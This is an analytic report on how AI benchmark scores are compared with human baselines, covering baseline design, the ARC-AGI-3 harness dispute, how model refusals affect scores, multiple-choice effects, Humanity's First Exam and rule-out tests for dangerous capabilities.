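The human baseline for SQuAD 1.1, an earlier version of SQuAD, treated one of at least three answers to each question as the human attempt and compared it with the rest, without averaging or voting. The task was to mark the shortest phrase that answered the question, so a person who marked a slightly longer phrase than the others could lose the point for an exact match. Models eventually beat this baseline by 8.3 points. On SQuAD 2.0, whose baseline used a majority vote, they led by 4.1 points.

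Pay and training also differed. Workers on one SuperGLUE task earned an average of $3.60 an hour, while those on six others earned $23.75 and first had to do well in a training round. Declerck and colleagues suspect that low pay contributed to some of the low human scores, but they did not test this by varying pay. They have more direct evidence of faults in the answer keys. One question about motion included both "Mass of the object" and "The object's mass" as possible answers, and the key marked the first as true and the second as false. A careful person would lose a point on this question, while a model trained on similar data might learn the quirks that led to such labels.

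Declerck and colleagues found no real evidence that the models of the time had superhuman ability. They also said they had not shown people to be better, since nobody had run a fair comparison.

### What a baseline should record, and what it costs

Declerck and colleagues want benchmark makers to train and motivate the people they test, describe who they were and how much they were paid, explain how individual answers became a score, and publish those answers. Wei and colleagues (2025) reviewed published human baselines and proposed a checklist for future ones. McCaslin and colleagues cite that work in their reporting standard, which requires developers to state at least the number of participants and their qualifications. For full credit, developers must also describe how they recruited participants, including anything likely to bias the sample. Ideally, they would use a power calculation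 to work out in advance how many people the study needs to detect a gap of a given size.

A checklist can reveal whom a baseline describes, but evaluators still have to choose the right population for their claim. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least completed upper secondary education, tested under the same conditions as the models. That sample would suit claims about people in general. It would be a poor baseline for a laboratory that wants to know whether a model can check a chemist's work, because most adults with a secondary education would do badly at the task and almost any competent model would beat them.

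For such a purpose, the baseline should come from specialists, as in *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the outcomes of scientific experiments. *SciPredict* recruited experts who had not helped build the benchmark and matched them to questions by field. Of these experts, 74.4% had doctorates. The published percentages all fit a group of 39 people, which would mean 19 biologists, 13 chemists and seven physicists. Seven physicists is a small sample, but the percentages let readers see this and treat claims about physics with more caution.

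Another option is to report results for several groups separately, so that readers can choose the relevant comparison instead of relying on an average of dissimilar people. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of cognitive abilities, recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. Groups of 12 are still small. If abilities within a group have a standard deviation of 10 points, the choice of participants alone gives the group's average a standard error of nearly three points.

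Good human baselines are expensive, which is one argument for accepting a rough baseline over none. At the published rates, ARC-AGI-2's participants received around $100,000 in total, and rooms and staff cost extra. An expert baseline for Humanity's Last Exam would need people in more than a hundred subjects. If two experts spent half an hour on each of the 2,500 questions at $100 an hour, it would cost $250,000. That would have been reasonable for a benchmark that offered $500,000 in prizes for its questions, but few benchmark teams have that much money.

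Cheap baselines can also be informative. *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance* (2026) took its baseline from the existing records of an online course on shipping hazardous cargo. After a correction, candidates averaged 87.7%. The study lists three limits of this figure: the candidates ranged from newcomers to experienced practitioners, they took the test right after seeing the course material, and in practice they would look up the rules instead of relying on memory. Knowing this, a reader can sensibly use the figure to check, for instance, whether a model does about as well as people who have just taken the course.

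The objection is therefore right about large gaps, such as the 42-point lead that SimpleBench's nine participants once held. It is much weaker once a model comes within a few points of the baseline. It also fails for a number like the 90% on Humanity's Last Exam, which readers can't adjust because they don't know what it measures.

Much of what Declerck and colleagues recommend takes little extra work once a team has tested people. If the team published each participant's answers without names, anyone could calculate the average, the best individual score and the majority-vote result, then choose the one that fits the claim. ARC Prize has published the data from its human tests, so outsiders can check estimates such as the 53% against the individual attempts.

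## Whether people and models take the same test

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's hidden games with one software harness and 99.9% on the same games with another. Changing the harness added about 37 points, so the conditions of a test can matter as much as the choice of people for the human baseline.

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tries to put all test-takers, human or AI, through exactly the same procedure, according to its testing policy.

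### Scoring a game by its moves

The benchmark consists of 135 small video games without instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but has to find out what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions a player takes, meaning moves that affect the game. Thinking costs nothing. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the level score is

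S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

With a baseline of 10 actions, a model that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Squaring the ratio heavily penalizes trying moves at random. The cap of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from making up for poor play elsewhere. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's documentation both give 1.15 as the maximum.

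A game's score is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. Suppose a game has five levels with baselines of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 actions. A model completes the first four in 10, 40, 30 and 80 actions but never finishes the fifth, so its level scores are 1, 0.25, 1, 0.25 and 0. Its score for the game is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0)/15 = 0.37

A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which is 10/15 here. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

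To save money, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level. According to the paper, the effect is negligible because a level completed that slowly would earn only 4%. But a model that hits the limit on level 2 also cannot play levels 3 to 5, which carry 12/15 of the weight. People had a time limit instead, so this rule works against models that learn slowly at first.

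### The human run behind the 100%

About ten members of the public tried each game. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and uses the median as the baseline. If the number of people is even, it uses the higher of the two middle counts. The baseline was originally the second-best player's count, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, but that count could depend on luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly, and that choice could put the lowest action count out of reach.

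People who failed a level don't affect its baseline. Twelve people played the public game "sp80" and only two finished it, so the slower of those two sets the baseline for the last level. Across the 25 public games, people finished 145 of their 342 attempts, or 42%. To score 100%, a player would therefore have to complete every level at the pace of the median finisher, and most of the people tested would score much less. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

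By that standard, even Astra's lower score of 62.7% may be better than the average person's. The comparison is uncertain because the average person's 48% comes from the public games and Astra's 62.7% from 55 semi-private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize describes them as harder in its testing policy. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the official harness, which supports the paper's description. If the semi-private games are harder for people too, the average person would score less than 48% on them.

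### Time, pay, attempts and practice

The time limits favored models. People had 90 minutes for a whole session, and in each game they were prompted to finish after 20 minutes and cut off at 30. A model could reason for as long as its settings allowed. With the standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. More effort did not always raise the score, however, since Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none.

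Few people seem to have run out of time. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than 5.9 minutes. As on ARC-AGI-2, the pay gave people a reason to skip hard tasks. They received $115 to $140 for the session plus $5 for each game they solved. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes, and if people solve 42% of games, each new game earned them an average bonus of about $2.10. Someone who was stuck after six minutes would need roughly an 80% chance of solving the game in another 14 minutes to earn as much as they would by moving on to new games. ARC Prize excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games.

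People earned the bonus for solving a game, regardless of how many actions they took. This gave them a reason to try moves quickly instead of thinking first, which probably raised their action counts and made the baseline easier to beat. Nobody tested other pay schemes, so the size of this effect is unknown. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) also warns against treating human-like efficiency as a definition of good reasoning, because two players can take the same number of actions without learning the same thing.

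Extra attempts help whichever side gets them, which is usually the model. ARC-AGI-3 gave people one attempt per game and uses a single run for each model setting. However, OpenAI's results table lists the best score at any reasoning effort, so Astra's 99.9% is the highest of six runs. This made little difference, because the lowest of the six was 96.7%. Repeated attempts matter more on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four.

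Practice is harder to compare. No participant had seen the games before, though many had presumably played other video games. The designers limited that advantage by avoiding similarities with existing games. Developers, however, can train models on thousands of imitations of the games. ARC Prize suspects that something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, because Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' number code for colours, such as 3 for green, which the prompt never mentioned.

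Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and the model raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this result with the model's performance on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, and it scored below the older model on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning says the pattern is consistent with training on this type of game, but his test can't show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributes the ARC-AGI-3 record to better reasoning, and both explanations may be partly right.

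### The same information in a different form

In ARC Prize's test, people looked at a coloured picture, while the models got a text version of its 4,096 cells. ARC Prize says that both received identical information, with no advantage for either side, and the models' prompt does contain little more than an instruction to win the game they are playing.

The text format should favour people, although researchers disagree about how much it matters. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that the format is not the obstacle. On a variant of the game "tr87", Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a special harness and 97.1% with a Duke University harness that let it run code on its action history. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues the opposite, that results on the benchmark depend on perception rather than planning. The Duke result doesn't settle the disagreement, because running code may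 also help a model interpret the grid.

The tools gave the model an advantage, because people had no code interpreter or even a scratch pad. But the tools did not help on another game, "bp35", where Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% with and without the Duke harness. Two of 14 people finished that game.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

The dispute over the harness began before Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI examined why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly and found two causes in the official software. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, keeping only a record of its moves with brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI reran the public games with reasoning retained and with compaction, which summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

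OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but it already used these settings in its own products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to every customer. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but found this acceptable if they report settings and costs clearly.

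ARC Prize then tested Astra both ways. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets the model choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
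|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard harness and maximum effort. The best run with the adapter cost $18,817, compared with $26,098 for the best run on the standard harness.

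When OpenAI declared the benchmark saturated, it listed Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra had used the company's own harness, while Sol had used the standard one. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

Despite its dispute with OpenAI, ARC Prize agrees that Astra has surpassed human parity by the benchmark's own measure, and calls this a material milestone. It reports that Astra, using the adapter at maximum effort, needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. But it does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. The games have fixed rules and definite goals,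 unlike much of the world.

The standard harness is better for comparing models with one another because every model gets the same interface. Astra was still 37 points short of 100% on that harness, so OpenAI's claim of saturation holds only for the adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's later score of 100% also came with a provider adapter.

The adapter is fairer than the standard harness for comparing Astra with people. A person remembers why they made a move and can build on that thought at the next one. The standard harness is more like a relay in which a new player takes over after every move with only the previous players' notes. Nobody has tested people in such a relay, but they would probably need many more actions.

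ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. Deciding what to write down is a useful skill, and it is reasonable to demand it of a very general system, but the people who set the baseline did not have to show it. They kept their own memories and had nothing to write on.

### When a model declines to answer

On a question-and-answer test, how evaluators handle refusals can decide whether a model beats people. Anthropic screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 with classifiers, programs that flagged questions about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and AI model engineering. In the service that most evaluators used, a flagged question produced a refusal. The evaluator could count the refusal as a failure or pass the question to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

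Vals AI, which tests models independently, scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond in two ways. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the model scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Counting refusals as failures lowered its rank from second to 94th. The human expert baseline of 81.2% is about 12 points below the first score and 26 points above the second.

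Passing questions to another model favours Fable 5, which gets credit for what the other model knows. Counting refusals as failures favours the human experts, because no classifier kept them from seeing the questions. The scores reflect what a customer would get, 55.56% without the fallback and 93.18% with it, but neither measures what Fable 5 itself knows.

The gap of 37.6 points between the two scores corresponds to about 75 of the 198 questions, all of which Opus 4.8 answered correctly after Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 must therefore have refused at least 75 questions and answered at most 123. It got 110 of those right, which is at least 89%. But the classifiers targeted biology and chemistry, so the questions it answered were probably mostly physics, which makes the experts' average over all three subjects a poor comparison.

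Models also decline to answer when their confidence is low. SimpleQA Verified consists of 1,000 factual questions without answer options. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them when it received only the question, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. Epoch AI reports the share of all questions answered correctly, so Haiku could not have scored above 18%, even if it could have answered more of them correctly.

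On 27 August 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that the test is a guessing game with no penalty for being wrong. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The instruction helps cautious models most. On a benchmark that also tested people, it would favour the models unless the people received it too.

The new instruction makes scores a better measure of what models can recall, but it also discourages models from declining to answer when they are unsure, which can be useful. Suppose one model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 50. A second model gives the same 50 answers but guesses on the rest and gets five of those right. The second model leads by 45% to 40% on the share of questions answered correctly. Google, which created this version of the test, uses the harmonic mean of the share of all questions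 answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. On that measure, the first model leads by 53% to 45%. Someone who will act on the answers without checking them may well prefer the first model.

### Choosing an answer or producing one

Answer options help test-takers who do not know the answer by letting them rule some out. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive reasoning about images and video, includes a clip of a person who runs after a bus and then stops, and the test-taker has to infer why. If one of four options were that the person had forgotten how to run, anybody could reject it without watching the clip.

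Let k be the share of questions to which a test-taker knows the answer. On the others, the test-taker rules out m of c options and guesses among the rest. The expected score is

k + (1 − k)/(c − m)

Someone who knows 40% of the answers would score 40% on open questions. On multiple-choice questions with four options, they would average 55% by guessing blindly on the rest, or 70% if they could first rule out two wrong options each time. Multiple choice therefore favours whichever group, people or models, is better at spotting wrong options. Models might also pick up clues that have nothing to do with the subject, such as the correct option usually being longer than the others.

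On MMLU's four-option questions in 2020, crowdworkers scored 34.5% and GPT-3 scored 43.9%. If every wrong answer was a blind guess, the crowdworkers answered about 13% of the questions correctly without guessing, and GPT-3 about 25%. GPT-3's score was about a quarter higher than the crowdworkers', but by this estimate it got twice as many right without guessing. Akhtar and colleagues compared answer formats across different benchmarks, not on the same questions, so their comparison can't show how much options add to a score.

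*Humanity's Sixth Sense* avoids the effect of answer options by having test-takers answer in their own words. Its human participants, reportedly 20 people working under the same free-form conditions as the models, passed 93.1% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the paper, passed 53.6% at maximum reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 55.4% (±4.2 points) on Scale Labs' October 2026 leaderboard, so it was level with Astra and about 38 points behind people.

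The gap is too large to be due to the small sample. It also can't be due to people being better at eliminating wrong answers, because neither people nor models were given options to choose from. People do have more practice, from a lifetime of everyday experience such as seeing others run for a bus. But the test is meant to measure the intuition that such experience produces, so this practice isn't an unfair advantage.

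### Equal conditions or best conditions

Giving people and models the same information, tools and number of attempts makes a difference in their scores more likely to reflect a difference in ability. It also limits how far a developer can raise a score by adjusting the harness, the software around the model. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level with a harness from Nvidia. Much of the credit for such a result may belong to the people who built the harness.

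But testing people and models under the same conditions can put one of them at a disadvantage. A person would find it hard to play a video game shown as a grid of numbers, and a model that loses its reasoning after each move can't play as it was trained to. Supporters of best conditions would let each work in the way that suits it. An employer choosing between a person and a model cares how well each does with its usual tools, not with the tools they share.

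Evaluators often apply the argument for best conditions only to models. They give the model the software that suits it best and high reasoning effort, then compare it with people who had one attempt and no notepad. ARC Prize tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model wrote its own maze solver and other programs, and warned that people had worked without such tools. A score from that harness can show what Astra achieves with its tools, but not whether it would beat people who also had tools.

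A test of general ability should give people and models conditions that are equal in effect, though the format can differ, such as a picture for people and a suitable encoding for models. If the claim is about who would do a job better, both need the best conditions. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize could give new participants a notepad and a bonus for every action they save. At the old rate of about $13 per attempt plus $5 per solved game, testing ten people on each of the 55 semi-private games would cost less than $10,000 before the new bonus, rooms and staff, while Astra's 99.9% run cost almost twice as much.

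## What a score above the human baseline shows

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind published Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of 544 simple questions, some with images. In one, the test-taker looks at a picture of coffee mugs and counts those at the front with no steam rising from them. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% correctly on a single try, while human raters averaged 90.8% (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A reader could easily conclude from these scores that Astra has better common sense than people.

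Developers make claims of this kind too. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI, who said that the model "surpasses top human intelligence in some domains". Brown's remark does not specify the domains or the people. The conclusion about common sense at least has a test behind it, and it depends on three premises:

1. Astra scored at least as high as people on the test.
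2. The test is a fair sample of the ability, in this case common sense.
3. A score reflects the same ability in Astra as it does in people.

If all three are true, Astra's common sense is at or above human level. The same score can be valid evidence for one conclusion but not for another.

### Scoring at least as high as people

A higher score may not establish that a model did better than people, as SimpleBench's 2.9-point margin showed. Astra has a larger lead, 7.0 points, on Humanity's First Exam. The exam has 136 seed questions, each with three variations, and Faisal reports that for each seed question, at least three of four raters answered correctly. If the raters' 90.8% score refers to the seed questions, they got 494 of 544 answers right. If those answers are independent, the standard error of the raters' score is 1.2 points. Astra's would be 1.3 points even if each seed question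 and its variations counted as one question. The lead is then about four times its standard error of 1.8 points.

The lead would be much less certain if the same four people had answered every question. If their abilities had a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the lead would be 5.3 points. Having different people answer different questions would reduce this uncertainty.

On the other hand, the selection of questions favoured people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of four raters answered correctly, which raised the raters' average. If all the questions were equally hard, a new rater would score about 87%. They also kept a seed question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries. GPT-6.2 Astra was not among the five, but it may share some of their weaknesses. Its lead on unselected questions could therefore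 be larger than 7.0 points.

In The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math CSAT questions* (2026), a reporter gave Claude Opus 5.5 the English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. It answered all 74 correctly, so a student could at best tie with it. But the model checked two of its answers by running Python code, which students can't do in the exam hall. A perfect score on 74 questions is also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4% on similar questions.

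### What trick questions sample

Only 16 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam belong to the category "Commonsense and Physical Reasoning". A model that got all 16 wrong and everything else right would still score 97%. Another 52 test whether a model can follow strict rules, such as formatting instructions, that conflict with what it would naturally write. Counting mugs and obeying instructions may loosely be called common sense, but people who say a model has common sense usually mean more.

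The mix of questions can also decide which model leads. Mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, as Riemer and Peter (2026) point out in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. Suppose one model scores 70% on mathematics and 40% on everything else, while another scores 50% and 52%. The first model leads 52% to 51% overall, although it is 12 points behind on the other 59% of the exam.

Trick questions are an unusual sample because their writers look for cases where the obvious answer is wrong. They measure whether a test-taker notices that a familiar-looking question needs a different approach. Most everyday questions contain no such trap, so a score on trick questions is weak evidence of how often a model would fail in ordinary use. But ordinary questions would be a poor test of this skill, since a model could answer nearly all of them without it. Driving tests include an emergency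 stop for a similar reason, even though most journeys don't require one.

Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) considers how much these failures matter. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one question from GSM8K, an old set of school mathematics problems. The question is something of a trick, perhaps unintentionally, and people get it wrong too. Some models also recommended walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Epoch AI compares such lapses to human cognitive biases because they often come from not thinking carefully enough. In its view, they are getting harder to find and probably have limited practical importance, because a model that makes such a mistake during a long task will often catch it later. They are still evidence against the strongest claims that AI is infallible.

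The evidence since May supports the view that lapses are getting harder to find. In May and June, Kelly and colleagues wrote 321 seed questions that at least one of their five models answered incorrectly, but one error in four tries was enough to count, and the models included the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra answered nearly 98% of the final questions correctly. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon to test LLM reliability* also reports significant progress on the exam over the previous six months.

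It is harder to settle whether the remaining lapses matter in practice. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, argues that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks because small errors compound. If each step has a 97% chance of success and any error ruins the task, the chance of completing it falls below half at 23 steps.

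But by the same calculation, people would do even worse, failing most eight-step tasks at the raters' 90.8% accuracy. People complete much longer tasks because they notice and correct many of their mistakes. If a model with 97% accuracy per step caught nine out of ten of its errors, it would have about an even chance of finishing a 230-step task. The disagreement between Epoch AI and Rojas therefore depends largely on how often models catch their own errors. Humanity's First Exam can't settle it, because each question calls for a single reply, with no later steps in which the model could notice a mistake.

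Some systems act directly on a model's answers. If a warehouse uses a model to count the boxes in 1,000 photographs a day and orders stock based on each count, 97.8% accuracy means about 22 wrong counts a day. An error rate that hardly matters in a conversation could be unacceptable there, even if people would make more mistakes.

### Whether the same score means the same ability

A person's score on a few questions is informative partly because people's abilities carry over to similar questions and last over time. Someone who can count five mugs can normally count five bottles, and can still do so the next day. Humanity's First Exam tests how far this is true of models. Each seed question forms a family with three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic. On the exam's main measure, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions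 correctly on each of four attempts.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models and sampled each question six times. According to Faisal, the models could not search the web or run code. GPT-6.2 Astra passed 92.4% of the families, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5%, and Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%. The weakest model passed 18.6%.

These results show that errors cluster within families. Astra failed 7.6% of the families, but it would have failed about 30% if its 2.2% of wrong answers had been spread at random. If all of its errors fell within the families it failed, it answered correctly about 71% of the time on those families. The top five models solved every family at least once, so they could answer the questions but did not always do so.

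Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception, while 58% of the questions include an image. A question with an image was therefore about twice as likely to be answered incorrectly as one without. Extra reasoning time also helped much less with visual tasks than with text. A person who can solve graduate-level mathematics can almost certainly count the mugs in a photograph, but we can't safely assume the same of a model.

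The published human figure is for a single attempt, apparently at the seed questions alone, so it doesn't measure how consistent people are. It therefore can't show that an inconsistent model lacks an ability that people have. Suppose a person has a 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly and always repeats the same answer. If their mistakes on the four questions in a family are independent, they will pass 68% of the families. If their mistakes are instead independent across all 16 attempts at a family, they will pass only 21%. Real people's mistakes probably cluster too, which would raise both figures, but we can't assume that people would beat Astra's 92.4%. To find out, DeepMind would have to give people the same 16 attempts at each family.

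*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) raises similar doubts about MMLU, an older test of 57 academic subjects. Six models scored an average of 7.0 percentage points lower on reworded questions, and 19.8 points lower in both law and ethics. A 7.0-point drop would take a model that scored 91% from just above MMLU's expert estimate of 89.8% to well below it.

This comparison would be unfair if people also scored lower on the new wording. Some changes may have made questions harder to understand, and people can also recognise familiar exam questions. Testing people on both versions would show how much of the drop in scores is specific to models. *Large Language Model Psychometrics*, a 2025 review, reports that small changes to a prompt or to the order of answer options can systematically change models' answers, but that findings on reliability are mixed and depend on the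 model and the test.

A better comparison needs human results for each question. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes ReliabilityBench, a set of 401 questions with success rates from 189 people in the United States and Britain. Each question has 27 prompt variations. Researchers can use these data to check whether models fail on the questions that people find hard or on ones that almost everyone gets right. But the published data don't link answers to individuals, so researchers can't use them to tell whether models resemble one group of people more than another.

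Riemer and Peter argue that human and machine intelligence are fundamentally different. They compare a high test score to a calculator's success with equations, which doesn't mean that the calculator understands mathematics. But a company can still rely on a calculator to add up its invoices. A claim about what a model can do requires evidence that its performance holds up across new questions, wordings and attempts, but doesn't require the model to work the way a person does. A claim that the model understands mathematics as a person does would need other evidence.

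### From the exam to the job

Employers and professions use exams because people who have one ability tend to have related ones. Someone who passes a bar exam can usually also remember a client's instructions, ask for missing information and tell when a case is beyond them, although the exam may test none of these directly. Riemer and Peter argue that this makes the exam a reasonable predictor of competence for people but not for models, which could give correct legal answers without being able to counsel a nervous client or use judgement in unclear situations.

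Early feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra shows what such a gap might look like. According to thezvi, most of the feedback was negative, and the model can solve extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what a user wants. These are users' impressions, not a controlled comparison, but they concern a skill that an exam with clearly stated questions hardly tests.

The best reply is that models' abilities are also correlated. If models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others, a score is some evidence of performance beyond the test. The table shows five models' scores on SimpleBench's trick questions and on the academic questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

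| Model | SimpleBench | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 2.7% |
| o1 | 40.1% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5 | 56.7% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.4% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 38.3% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. This is high for two such different tests, and it is evidence against the claim that a model's score measures only performance on that test. Indices that combine many benchmarks into one number rely on such correlations.

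Five models are a small sample, though, and part of the correlation comes from time. Children's height and vocabulary are correlated because both increase with age. Likewise, newer models may do better on both tests because developers improved two separate skills. Comparing models of about the same age reduces this problem. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came out within months of each other, and they rank in opposite order on the two tests, although their gap on SimpleBench is small enough to be due to chance.

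Exam scores can correlate perfectly with job performance across models and still mean something different for a model than for a person. Suppose three models score 60%, 75% and 90% on a law exam and can do 10%, 25% and 40% of a junior lawyer's tasks. The correlation is 1, and the model with the highest score is the best at the job. But if people who score 90% can do 85% of the tasks, anyone who judged the best model by human standards would expect it to do more than twice as many tasks as it can.

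A model that matches people on one benchmark can also fall far behind them on another. GPT-6 Astra was within a tenth of a point of the human baseline on SimpleBench, but almost 40 points behind people on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test of intuitive reasoning about images and video. Correlated scores across benchmarks are good evidence that one model is more capable than another across a range of tasks, but much weaker evidence that a model that equals people on one task will equal them on the next.

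Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) states that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". Testing research work itself would be more direct. However, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI developer, has noted that tests of complex real-world work are far harder to build than academic benchmarks, which are easy to create and measure, as The Decoder reported.

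One solution is to use judges who already assess people's work. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. Epoch AI suggests extending this approach to research papers, law review articles and short-story contests. If a model repeatedly got articles into law reviews, that would be good evidence that it can write them, and more direct evidence than a bar exam score. Testing whether the model can advise a client would still require a different test.

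### A claim the evidence can support

The claim that GPT-6.2 Astra has better common sense than people goes beyond the evidence in two ways. Only 16 of the exam's questions fall under common-sense and physical reasoning, and the raters are not known to represent people in general. The comparison also covers accuracy on one attempt, not consistency. A claim that stays within the evidence would be:

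In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra correctly answered 97.8% of the 544 simple text and image questions in Humanity's First Exam, with one attempt per question and no web search or code. This was 7.0 points above the human average of 90.8%. Four human raters answered each question, also with one attempt, but they apparently saw only the exam's 136 seed questions.

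## Safety decisions that rest on comparisons with people

A low score is reassuring on a test of a dangerous skill, such as troubleshooting experiments with viruses. If a model does worse than a beginner on questions about laboratory work, it is unlikely to be much help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Once the model beats the beginner, and then the expert, that argument no longer works. The model may still be harmless, because a high score on written questions doesn't establish that it can help anyone in a laboratory, but the developer now needs other evidence.

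### Why a low score is better evidence than a high one

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks released with it in February, distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests. A rule-out test can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, while a rule-in test can show that a model has one, so it sets a higher bar and requires consistent success. Most of Anthropic's tests for catastrophic risks are rule-out tests. If a model passes one, the test can no longer rule out the danger, but this doesn't prove that the model is dangerous.

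The theory part of a driving test is similar. Someone who doesn't know what a red light means can't drive safely, but a person can get full marks without ever having driven.

Failing an easy test can change the estimate of whether a model has a dangerous skill much more than passing it does. Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model has the skill. A model with the skill would pass the test 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time, because textbooks contain many of the answers. The chance that the model has the skill and fails is 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the chance that it lacks the skill and fails is 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.32. If the model fails, the chance that it has the skill therefore drops from 20% to 0.01/0.33, or 3%. If it passes, the same calculation gives 0.19/0.67, or 28%.

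As models learn more from textbooks, those without the skill will pass more often too. If they pass 95% of the time, as models with the skill do, a pass leaves the estimate unchanged at 20%. Evaluators can then no longer use the saturated test to lower the estimate from 20% to 3%.

Anthropic usually bases the threshold for each test on the performance of a reference person. STREAM, a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, gives an invented example in which a developer announces in advance how it will interpret a model's score. A score below 60%, the average for undergraduates in science and engineering, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skill. A score of 60% or more would be minor evidence for the skill and would call for further tests.

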